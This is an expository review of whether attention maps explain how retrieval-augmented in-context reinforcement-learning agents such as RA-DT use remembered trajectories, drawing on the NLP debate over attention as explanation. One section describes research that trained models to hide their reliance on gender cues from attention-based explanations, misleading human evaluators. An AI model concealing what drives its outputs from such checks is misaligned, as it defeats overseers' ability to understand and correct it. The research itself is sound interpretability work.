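# Reading attention maps to explain how in-context agents use retrieved trajectories

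## How a sequence-model agent reads a retrieved trajectory

An attention map is a grid of numbers showing how much weight a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, gave to each part of its input when computing an output. Researchers use these maps to explain what a network did. Some of them study agents that act in simulated rooms, mazes and games and keep a memory of earlier attempts. Before it moves, such an agent retrieves the record of an earlier attempt, and a transformer processes that record together with the current situation. The agent may then repeat the recorded actions or do something different. A map of the attention over the record seems like the obvious place to look for the reason behind its choice.

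*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024; published in the 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents) introduces RA-DT, an agent of this kind, and uses attention maps to argue that it can imitate a good attempt and behave differently from a bad one. The underlying problem also affects other systems. *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for language-model agents, retrieval can find a past attempt that may be relevant without settling how the agent should use it.

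### A room with an invisible goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, aiming for a high total. Schmied and colleagues took their attention maps from a very small task of this kind, the 10×10 version of Dark-Room. The room is an empty grid with one unmarked goal cell. The state is the agent's coordinates, and the actions are up, down, left, right and stay. The agent receives +1 for every step it spends on the goal and 0 for every other step. After each 100-step episode, the agent returns to its starting cell (0,0) and the goal stays in place. Since the agent's current coordinates don't indicate where the goal is, it has to infer the location from the rewards of earlier steps and episodes.

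*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of the task, with a 9×9 room and 20-step episodes that began in the centre. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the room to 10×10 and held back 20 of the 100 possible goals for testing, a split that Schmied and colleagues kept. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) still uses the same grid, 100 steps and 80 training goals.

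A trajectory is the record of one attempt, that is, the sequence of its states, actions and rewards. From the rewards one can compute a further quantity, the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Suppose the goal is at (4,6). A direct route from (0,0) takes 4 + 6 = 10 moves, and an agent that then stays put collects a reward on each of the remaining 90 steps. Its return-to-go at the start is 90 (or 91 if the arriving move also earns a reward). An attempt that never finds the goal has a return-to-go of 0 throughout.

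| Step | Position on a direct route | Reward | Return-to-go | Reward, failed attempt | Return-to-go, failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (4,1) | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | (4,6) | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | (4,6) | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | (4,6) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two attempts have identical rewards for the first ten steps. In those steps, the return-to-go separates a good record from a bad one, and it can't be known until the episode ends. RA-DT's pseudocode appends only states, actions and rewards while the agent is acting, so the returns-to-go in a stored record are presumably calculated afterwards.

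### Predicting actions from a desired return

RA-DT extends the Decision Transformer, which treats a trajectory the way a language model treats a sentence. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned every step into three tokens, the units a transformer works on: one for the return-to-go, one for the state and one for the action. They then trained the network on a fixed collection of recorded trajectories to predict the recorded action at each state. They proposed this method as a replacement for the usual approach in reinforcement learning, which is to estimate how valuable each state or action is and use those estimates to improve the agent's behaviour.

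During training, the return-to-go is calculated from rewards already recorded. When the agent acts, its future rewards are unknown, so the experimenter supplies a desired return instead. The network outputs the action that tended to accompany such a return from such a state in its training data. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return and repeats. In Dark-Room, an agent with a target of 90 therefore has 90 in every return slot of its current record until it receives a reward. A stored record of a failed episode would have zeros in those slots.

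Schmied and colleagues draw a new target return before every episode. On the small grid, they draw it from a normal distribution centred on 90. They found that varying the target worked better than fixing it, and they assume that a fixed target biases the agent towards particular goal locations. The counting in the table supports this assumption, because a return of exactly 90 is the best possible result only for goals ten moves from the start, and only nine of the hundred cells are at that distance.

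To test whether conditioning on a desired return does more than imitation, Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with plain imitators trained on only the best 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data. On most environments it was competitive with the best of these imitators, which they took as a sign that it can concentrate on one part of its data after training on all of it. If so, the desired return largely selects which recorded behaviour to reproduce.

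### Learning from what is in the context

A Decision Transformer on its own does not improve with practice, so *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) excludes it. In in-context reinforcement learning, a model improves over repeated attempts by using what is in its context, or current input, while its parameters stay unchanged. A model meets this definition if its scores rise as experience with a new task accumulates in the context.

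Laskin and colleagues coined the term and introduced a method called Algorithm Distillation. They recorded the whole learning history of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks, from its poor early attempts to expert play, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of that history. To predict accurately, the network must produce slightly better behaviour than its input shows. Lee and colleagues trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer more directly, to predict the best action for a state from a set of recorded interactions with the same task. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), most work in the field uses small models trained from scratch in games or robotics. RA-DT fits that description.

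Both methods keep entire episodes in the input. Schmied and colleagues' comparison gave each method two episodes, which is 200 steps on the small grid but 1,600 on a 40×20 grid. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length. RA-DT avoids the long input by keeping past episodes in an external memory and fetching one piece when needed. Language-model agents now use the same principle. The agent in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) retrieves into its context from a fixed bank of full past trajectories.

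### What an attention weight is

Attention is the operation by which one token in a transformer takes in information from others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form that RA-DT uses:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each token is a vector, a list of numbers. The network multiplies these vectors by matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value for each token, which it stacks into the matrices Q, K and V. To update one token, the network multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may read from. The product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. If a key matches the query well, a large share of the corresponding value goes into the updated token.

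The typical size of the products grows with d, the number of entries in each query and key vector, and very large products would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. Dividing each product by the square root of d corrects for this and gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

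Each row of an attention map contains the attention weights for one reading token. The row sums to one because each weight is a numerator divided by the sum of all the numerators in that row. The head therefore always assigns a total weight of one, even if none of the tokens cont
ain anything useful. If 400 tokens have equal scores, each receives a weight of 0.0025.

A head is one such operation with its own learned matrices. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and mixes them with another learned matrix. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used cross-attention to let a half-finished translation draw on the source sentence. In RA-DT, the agent's current attempt supplies the queries, and the retrieved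 trajectory supplies the keys and values.

### How RA-DT fetches and reads a record

Schmied and colleagues first cut trajectories into pieces and compute an address for each, a single vector used to search for the piece. On the small grid, the address summarises 50 consecutive steps, and the memory returns those steps plus up to 50 that followed. The address leaves out the continuation because an agent in the middle of an episode has no future steps to match against it. The returned piece includes the continuation so that the transformer has access to what happened after a similar situation, which Schmied and colleagues found important for performance. A whole episode on this grid is 100 steps, so a piece can be a complete attempt.

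The addresses come from an embedding model, a network that maps a trajectory to a vector. One version of RA-DT uses a Decision Transformer trained on the same environment. The other uses BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, with a fixed random projection that converts states, actions and rewards into inputs BERT can process. Both versions compute the address by averaging the outputs for the state tokens only. Averaging over rewards, actions or returns-to-go worked less well.

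To fetch a record, RA-DT computes the same kind of vector for its last 50 steps and compares it with the stored addresses by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The 50 closest pieces become candidates. Each then gets a score

$$s_{\text{ret}} = s_{\text{rel}} + \alpha \, s_{\text{u}}$$

in which the first term is the similarity and the second is a measure of usefulness. Both run from 0 to 1, and α is 1 by default. The measure of usefulness changes between training and use. In training it is 1 for a piece from the same task (in Dark-Room, the same goal) and 0 for any other, regardless of how well the attempt went. At inference, when the trained agent faces a new goal, it is the total return of the episode from which the piece comes. The highest-scoring piece wins, and on the small grid the agent repeats the search before every step.

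Under the inference rule, RA-DT should read failed attempts mainly before its first success and successful ones mainly after it. The memory starts out empty and fills with the agent's own episodes. Suppose it holds one attempt that found the goal and a dozen that did not, and the scaling gives the best return among the candidates a 1 and the worst a 0. The successful attempt then scores at least 1, and no failed attempt can score more than 1, however similar it is. The search excludes little before this scoring, because each 100-step episode adds only two pieces and the first 25 episodes all fit among the 50 candidates. Comparing the agent's behaviour with good and bad records therefore largely means comparing late and early episodes.

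The selected trajectory enters the network through cross-attention. RA-DT represents each step with four tokens: state, action, reward and return-to-go. It has four layers with eight heads each and about 16 million parameters. By default, a cross-attention layer follows every self-attention layer, so information from the retrieved trajectory can enter at four points, although a single cross-attention layer at the bottom of the network performed about as well. The current trajectory contributes up to 50 steps, or 200 tokens, and the retrieved trajectory up to 100 steps, or 400 tokens. Each head's cross-attention map can therefore have 200 rows and 400 columns. If the cross-attention layers also have eight heads each, the network produces 32 such maps for a single move, with up to about 2.5 million weights in total.

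### What the network learned from

To collect training data, Schmied and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, separately on each of the 80 training goals and recorded every step. This produced 100,000 steps per goal, or 8 million in total, including both early wandering and later competent play. RA-DT learned to predict the recorded actions using retrieved pieces of the same data as additional input.

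Those pieces had to be relevant to the current input without nearly duplicating it. Reinforcement-learning records overlap heavily, and a nearly identical piece reveals the answer, which Schmied and colleagues write encourages copying instead of high-reward actions. They removed near-duplicates from the memory, discarded candidates whose similarity to the query exceeded 0.98, and randomly dropped a fifth of the query's tokens to make the results more varied. When they instead trained the network with pieces picked at random from all goals, most were irrelevant to the current action, and by their account the network learned to ignore its context altogether. Random pieces from the same goal worked better, and retrieved pieces worked best.

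On Dark-Room, Schmied and colleagues also replaced the retrieved piece with one drawn at random from the same task during the first ten steps of an episode, when the query is too short for a good match. They describe this among their training measures. If it also applies at inference, an agent that walks directly to (4,6) arrives before similarity search affects which piece it receives.

### Where the memory helps

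Schmied and colleagues tested RA-DT on held-out goals in Dark-Room. After 40 episodes, it had the highest average reward of the methods compared on all three grid sizes, but it came close to the optimum only on the smallest, 10×10. The plain Decision Transformer did not improve from one episode to the next, which is good evidence that RA-DT's improvement comes from the retrieved records. RA-DT leads the other in-context methods partly because it improves faster, since Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer kept improving towards the optimum when given 200 episodes on the 10×10 grid.

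Results were similar in a harder variant with a hidden key and a hidden door. In randomly generated 15×15 mazes, RA-DT was the only method to improve over 30 episodes, though its average reward was about 0.4 on new mazes, compared with 0.65 on the training mazes.

Schmied and colleagues also tested held-out tasks outside these worlds, from Meta-World (a simulated robot arm), DMControl (simulated bodies that balance, reach or walk) and Procgen (video games with generated levels). RA-DT had the highest average scores, but no method improved over repeated attempts. On the five Meta-World test tasks, RA-DT averaged 338 and the plain Decision Transformer 196, but about four fifths of that gap comes from one task, unlocking a door. Newer methods still have difficulty improving on held-out tasks. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), success on 45 Meta-World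 training tasks kept rising over 25 episodes under suitable settings, while success on the five held-out tasks stayed near zero under every setting tested.

Any evidence from attention maps about how RA-DT uses its memory comes from the small grid, a task that an agent cannot solve reliably without its memory.

### Copying, departure and avoidance

An agent at cell (2,3) might have a retrieved record of a failed attempt that passed through the same cell and moved right. Copying means taking the action that the retrieved trajectory took in the same or a similar state, so the agent copies if it also moves right. Any other action is departure. Avoidance is departure caused by the bad outcome in the record, which implies that the agent would have been more likely to follow the same route if the record had shown a return-to-go of 90 instead of 0.

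Comparing the two action sequences shows whether the agent copied the record or departed from it. The actions don't show avoidance directly, and departure alone is weak evidence for it. An agent that picks among the five actions at random departs from any record four times out of five. An agent may also leave a failed route because the desired return of 90 in its own input is associated with a different action in the training data, or because the record is too different from the present situation to have much effect.

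Agents often depart from good records too. There are 210 different shortest routes from (0,0) to (4,6), and an agent that has learned the goal's location from a record can take any of them. Lee and colleagues found that their model similarly used its data without repeating the wandering in it. Given sets of random moves with an average total reward of 1.1, the model earned 61.5 on average, and whenever the set contained a step onto the goal, it took a direct path there.

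Copying has the reverse problem, because two agents can agree without one influencing the other. Only two of the five actions can shorten the path to (4,6), so two agents that head there independently will often make the same move. Schmied and colleagues concede that, across the field, it remains unclear how much such agents learn from their context and how much they copy from it.

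## The case for reading attention maps as accounts of what the agent uses

An agent's moves don't show whether it copied a retrieved trajectory, so the next step is to look inside the network. The argument for attention maps is that, in RA-DT, anything the agent takes from a retrieved trajectory has to pass through cross-attention, and the attention weights determine how much of each token gets through. On this view, a map shows what the decision could draw on, though it may not fully explain the decision.

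### One route from the record to the action

For each token of the current attempt, a cross-attention head adds up the value vectors of the retrieved tokens, each multiplied by its attention weight. If a token has a weight of 0.001, the head passes on a thousandth of its value vector, which hardly matters unless that vector is very long. A token with almost no weight in any head or layer therefore had almost no direct effect on the action. High weights support only the weaker conclusion that the token's content reached the network at that move.

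Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the last state of the record and 0.25 on the last return-to-go, and spreads the remaining 0.15 evenly over the other 398 tokens of a full-length record, so that each gets less than 0.0004. To find where this head gets information about the goal, a researcher can start with two tokens instead of 400.

RA-DT suits this kind of reading better than most transformers. Usually tokens exchange information at every layer, so above the first layer the vector at one position also contains information from other positions, and a high weight on that position needn't mean that the network used the observation recorded there. Schmied and colleagues tried adding a transformer that mixed the retrieved tokens in this way, but left it out because it brought no substantial gain for the extra computation. A weight on the state token of step 40 is therefore a weight on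 the agent's coordinates at that step alone. In their variant with a single cross-attention layer, that layer's maps would cover the whole path from the retrieved record to the action.

The argument is strongest at the start of an episode. At the first step, the current attempt contains only the starting cell (0,0) and a desired return, which the program draws without regard to the goal. Neither gives the goal's location. If the agent still sets off in the right direction episode after episode, it must be getting that information from the record, which it can access only through cross-attention.

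Later in the episode, the agent's own moves become a second source of information. Earlier records influenced those moves, and the network can read them in the current attempt through self-attention. An agent that has already walked four cells to the right because of a record might keep going with little further attention to any record. The attention map for the fifth move would then understate the role of memory.

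### Maps of what agents remember

Researchers drew attention maps for agents before RA-DT. In some cases they already knew which past event mattered, so they could check the map against the rules of the task.

Chen and colleagues did this for the Decision Transformer. In their Key-to-Door task, the agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. It receives a single reward for reaching the door, but only if it picked up the key in the first room. After training on 10,000 random walks, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6 per cent of its attempts, compared with 3.1 per cent for random play.

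For their attention figure, Chen and colleagues modified the network to predict returns as well as actions, including the first return, which the experimenter normally supplies. Its estimate of the chance of success changed with events during the episode. They superimposed the attention weights from all timesteps of one successful episode and found high weights near the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to associate states with rewards.

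The map fits the task, since picking up the key is the one early event that decides the reward. But the modified network both chose moves and estimated the return, and the superimposed plot doesn't separate the weights that helped with each.

Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, drew attention maps for a network that only chooses actions. It estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In one of their grid worlds, the agent sees only a patch of two by three cells in front of it and has to go to the flag that matches the colour of a beacon somewhere in the grid. A network without memory never got above 50 per cent on any of their tasks, while the transformer reached 75 per cent on the 7×7 version of this one.

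In one run, every observation after the green beacon attended strongly to the observation containing it. In another, the agent passed a yellow flag before seeing any beacon and kept searching. It then found a red beacon and went to the red flag. Every observation after the red beacon attended strongly to the observation containing it.

A run in the 5×5 version is more informative. The agent needed the blue flag, but near the end it could see only the green one. The weights then fell on the earlier observation with the blue beacon and on the very first observation, which showed where the two flags stood relative to each other. The agent moved backwards to the blue flag. Those two observations are enough to work out that direction, so here the map gives a complete and plausible account of the move. Even so, Esslinger and colleagues noted that researchers were still studying whether attention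 weights can serve as explanations, and claimed only that the weights show which observations the agent "finds most valuable".

In *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions*, Robine, Höftmann and colleagues (2023) built a world model, a network that learns to predict how a game will continue so that an agent can practise on imagined play. Its input is a short history of states, actions and rewards from an Atari game. In an attention map for one moment in Assault, much of the weight fell on the current action and the last three states. Past actions received little weight, but two large positive rewards stood out. Robine and colleagues wrote that this "confirms" that the model uses the rewards in its input, and they suspected that the rewards marked events that help with prediction.

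They also gathered evidence that didn't depend on the map by training the system without rewards in the input on three randomly chosen games. Scores fell considerably in some cases and stayed about the same in others, probably because states and actions were sometimes enough for correct predictions. So rewards in the input can matter, but a map from one game is a poor guide to whether they matter in the next. The average maps also differed between games. In the road-crossing game Freeway, past states and rewards received more weight than usual when a car hit the player.

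None of this shows why the agent moved as it did, because the maps relate to the transformer's predictions, and a separate network chooses the moves in the real game without running the transformer.

### RA-DT with a successful and a failed record

In these three studies, the transformer read a single running sequence, but Schmied and colleagues applied the method to a separate trajectory retrieved from memory. They show two examples from the 10×10 Dark-Room, both with the goal at (4,6), and call the analysis qualitative. In each figure, the attention map has the agent's current attempt on the vertical axis and the retrieved trajectory on the horizontal axis. Drawings beside it show the recorded route and the agent's actual position. To keep the maps readable, they hid weights below a threshold and labelled only the tokens with the highest weights.

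The first record is an optimal attempt, with maps for timesteps 1, 5 and 10. High weights appear at the end of the record, especially on the last state and return-to-go, and on a state similar to the agent's current one, together with the action the recorded attempt took there. The agent begins by imitating the recorded actions, deviates from them later in the episode and still finds the goal. After it reaches the goal, the weights on states and returns-to-go at the end of the record drop considerably. Schmied and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent no longer needing to attend to the record.

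This fits what the task requires well. An optimal attempt ends on the goal, so its last state is (4,6), and a positive return-to-go shows that the attempt was still collecting rewards there. The action recorded at the matching state provides a usable next move. Together, these tokens could help the agent repeat recorded moves at first and later take a different route to the same destination. The drop on arrival also makes sense, because the agent's own sequence now contains a reward and the coordinates where it occurred.

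The second record comes from a failed attempt that ended at (9,5), on the far edge of the room and six moves from the goal. The last state and its return-to-go again receive high weights, as does a state from a similar timestep. This time the agent explores, taking a different route from the recorded one. Schmied and colleagues think it does so because the recorded attempt failed.

The paper mentions high weight on a recorded action when describing the successful case but not the failed one. A defender of the maps could cite this as evidence that they show what the agent uses, since a network about to repeat an action could be expected to read it. But two examples are too few to confirm this, especially when only the highest weights are labeled.

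Schmied and colleagues word their conclusion cautiously, writing that the analysis "suggests" that RA-DT "can develop capabilities" to imitate a positive experience or "to behave differently than a given negative experience". The figure does show the agent behaving differently from the negative experience. But they make stronger claims elsewhere, describing the agent as avoiding low-reward routes in the main text and citing the maps in the next part of the appendix as showing that RA-DT learned to copy or avoid. The maps can't show avoidance, because they contain no comparison that isolates the effect of the bad outcome.

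As further support, they counted how often the agent visited each cell over 40 episodes, for goals at (5,8), (5,1) and (4,6). They report that the agent tries to visit every cell at least once and reaches nearly all of them. Once it finds the goal, it stops exploring and starts to imitate.

The change after the first success fits the map of the successful record, because from then on the memory contains a route worth following. The wide coverage is weaker evidence that the agent avoids failed routes. The agent takes 4,000 steps over forty episodes in a room of 100 cells, and an agent moving at random would probably reach most of those cells too. The counts also combine all the episodes, so they can't show which record the agent was reading when it entered a new cell.

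The same appendix describes failed trials in which the agent repeated a useless sequence of actions until the episode ended. In one, it kept walking from (0,2) to (0,4) and back. The agent therefore doesn't always respond to failure in the current episode, even if it uses failed records from earlier ones.

### What happens before timestep 10

The random replacement of records during the first ten steps of an episode affects how to read the maps for timesteps 1 and 5. Schmied and colleagues don't specify whether it happens only in training or also when the trained agent acts. Their reason for it, that the query is short, applies in both phases. They also list only one minimum query length, although they list separate training and evaluation settings for the scoring rule, which differs between the two. Their public code should settle the question.

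If the replacement happens only in training, the early maps show what they appear to show. The similarity search has little information to compare at timestep 1, but the score also increases with return, so the agent will tend to receive a successful record once one is available.

If the replacement also happens while the agent acts, the records at timesteps 1 and 5 are random draws from its own earlier episodes. With one success among 13 stored attempts, the agent would draw part of the successful attempt about once in 13 draws, and it could get a different record at every step. The maps would still show how the network reads a record it receives, but they would no longer illustrate the memory picking out a useful record for the network to read.

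A more serious problem is that the drop in attention on arrival would coincide with a change in how the agent gets its records. A goal at (4,6) is ten moves from the start, so the agent can't arrive before timestep 10, when the similarity search would take over and perhaps retrieve a different record. Goals at other distances could show whether the drop comes from arrival or from the switch in retrieval. The agent can reach (1,2) in three moves and needs at least 17 for (8,9). If the weights dropped on arrival in both cases, the switch at timestep 10 couldn't be the reason.

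### Reading earlier episodes in a simulated house

*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger example. Its agent controls a simulated robot that has to find small objects, such as a bowl or an apple, in an unfamiliar house. The agent sees through a camera and has up to 500 steps per episode. Between episodes, the house and the objects stay the same, but the robot's starting position and the requested object change. The agent keeps its whole history in the input, where its transformer can attend to any part of it, instead of retrieving individual records.

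Over 15 episodes, the agent's success rate rose from 23 to 43 per cent. A version that could attend only to the current episode did not improve, so the gains depend on attention to earlier episodes. When Elawady and colleagues gave the agent 16 demonstrations of short routes by other agents, it did about 5 percentage points better than with 16 episodes of its own, although it had never seen a demonstration in training. These results show that the agent uses its history, and the maps help show which parts it attends to.

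To draw them, Elawady and colleagues let the agent act for 19 episodes in an unseen house, 2,455 steps in all, and inspected the attention heads. They found four patterns:

- Some heads give weight only to the current episode.
- Others also give weight to earlier episodes.
- A further group gives weight to the same tokens regardless of where episodes begin and end.
- The rest give no weight to any part of the input.

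In standard attention, a head must always put weight on the input, because the weights on the input sum to one. Elawady and colleagues added a learned key and value to each attention layer, so a head can put weight there instead. In their main experiments that value is zero, so a head that puts all its weight there contributes nothing. One head did this throughout the first episode and moved its weight to the input in later ones. A head that reads earlier episodes should do this, since there are none to read during the first.

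They inferred from the patterns that the agent can use its past experience, and then tested part of this more directly. They kept the 2,455-step history fixed, added one new observation with a request for a particular type of object, and repeated this for all 20 types. In a head that attends to earlier episodes, the weights moved to moments when the agent had seen the requested object, often several instances of it. Because the history was the same each time, the difference in the weights must come from the request.

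This is much firmer evidence than a map of a single run. It still measures attention weights rather than actions, but the agent's behaviour supports the same conclusion. When Elawady and colleagues requested an object for the first time in a house, the agent was more likely to find the object after completing more episodes there with other targets. The agent had evidently picked up useful information about objects it wasn't looking for, which is the information the attention head appears to recover.

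### What the maps establish at face value

RA-DT's attention maps show which parts of a record the network reads. With the goal at (4,6), it read the end of the record and a point that matched the agent's current situation, whether the recorded attempt had succeeded or failed. This reading also changes during an episode, with less weight on the end of the successful record after the agent reaches the goal. ReLIC's maps show a slower change, where a head starts to read the history only once it contains earlier episodes.

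## The case that attention weights do not explain a choice

An attention map can correctly show what a network read but poorly explain why it acted. Researchers in language processing studied this problem in 2019, when attention maps were already commonly printed beside a classifier's output to explain it. They worked with film reviews and medical notes rather than agents with a memory, so only some of their objections apply to RA-DT.

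### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and point out that an explanation can have one quality without the other.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows how attention weights can mislead people about what drove a prediction. The researchers trained networks to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue, and accuracy fell from 96.4 to 93.8 per cent when they anonymised the pronouns. They then trained a version that put almost no attention on gendered words but still relied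 on them. Three graduate students saw 50 biographies from each network, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the altered network's. Highlighting "medicine" was a convincing explanation for the answer "physician", even though the altered network still relied on gender. When the students rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, they gave the altered network 2.67, not far below the ordinary network's 3.00.

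Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it wouldn't need one. They also rule out testing explanations against correct answers provided by people, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes too.

This rule weakens much of the evidence from agents. When the weights fall on the key in Chen and colleagues' Key-to-Door task, or on the last state of a successful record in RA-DT, the map is plausible because it matches what a sensible solver would look at. But that match can't show whether the network chose its move for that reason.

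### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their main network was a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word, so the vector for each word also contains information about other words. A single attention layer computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and the network made its prediction from that sum.

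Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and with the change in output when the word is left out. They measured how closely the resulting word rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. For a simpler network that computed each word's vector from that word alone, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

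Jain and Wallace then changed the weights without changing the rest of the network. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically moved the output by only 0.006. Across their classification datasets, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01. The difference was often close to the largest their measure allows. If two maps emphasise different words but lead to the same prediction, at most one of them can identify the word responsible for it.

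In one exception, different weights did change the prediction when the network concluded from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in such summaries reveal the diagnosis, so the network has to attend to them.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that gradients are not a ground truth for word importance, and that a long list of irrelevant words can lower a rank correlation by adding noise. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and the effect of leaving words out, and those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

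### Removing what the network attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They ignored everything before the attention layer and tested only whether the layer's weights ranked its inputs by importance. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

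In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision of networks that attended to whole sentences. In most of the remaining cases, only removing the top sentence changed it, so the weights contain some information about importance. A text about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranked the items well, removing the few with the most attention should have been enough. Removing items in order of their gradients usually changed the decision after fewer removals. For every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In networks without such mixing, decisions changed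 after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

### Training a network to hide what it uses

Pruthi and colleagues showed that training can make a model give almost no attention weight to words it still uses. In another of their tasks, BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, had to label biographies as male or female, and the labels depended entirely on pronouns. It was right every time, and the head that attended most to the pronouns gave them 99.7 per cent of its weight. Without pronouns, its accuracy was 72.8 per cent. They then added a training penalty for attending to pronouns. The largest share of weight that any head gave to pronouns fell below 0.001 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

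Pruthi and colleagues found two ways a network can use pronouns while giving them little attention weight. A BiLSTM can move the pronouns' information into neighbouring words before the attention layer. Even after they set the pronouns' weights to zero, it labelled more than 99 per cent of biographies correctly. A simple network that couldn't mix information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer instead. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times the usual length contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on an ordinary one. When they set the pronouns' weights to zero in this network, accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent.

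### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had reported, but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. A film review in their data averages 179 words, and the classifier reduces it to one number, so it would be odd if only one set of weights produced that number. No trained network had produced the alternative weights, so they would never have appeared in an attention map. Even if a second explanation exists, the first can still be true.

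Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention by fixing all weights to be equal. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, barely changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because, if equal weights work well, showing that shuffled weights also work proves little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

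They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting values to measure how much the weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable. For single sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable.

To test the sceptical argument fairly, they trained complete networks, called adversaries, to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. Each adversary had to do this for all texts with one set of parameters. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries that scored as well as the originals, with attention weights that differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, on a measure with a maximum of about 0.69. But on most datasets, pushing the weights further apart made the adversary's predictions drift from the original's, and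 by more than the earlier search had suggested.

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a different, very simple network that saw each word in isolation, and forced it to use them. The adversaries they used for this test had even more divergent weights. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights from the original network | Weights from an adversary |
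|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks. The adversaries' weights did much worse on three of them, and on film reviews they did worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

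That seems right, but it is a finding about the task. The adversary for whole film reviews itself scored 0.905, as high as the original network, even though its weights were useless to other models. A map of its attention would have been a bad account of how it classified reviews, and its accuracy would not have revealed this. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction.

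Their answer to the title question therefore depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be a reasonable story about a prediction, a second story does not undermine it, and the way to judge it is to ask people. But if it has to identify which inputs led the network to its output, two networks that produce the same output with different weights cast doubt on it. An RA-DT map meets the lower standard if it gives a researcher an idea about the agent. To support the claim that the agent avoids failed routes, the map has to show which inputs led to the agent's choice.

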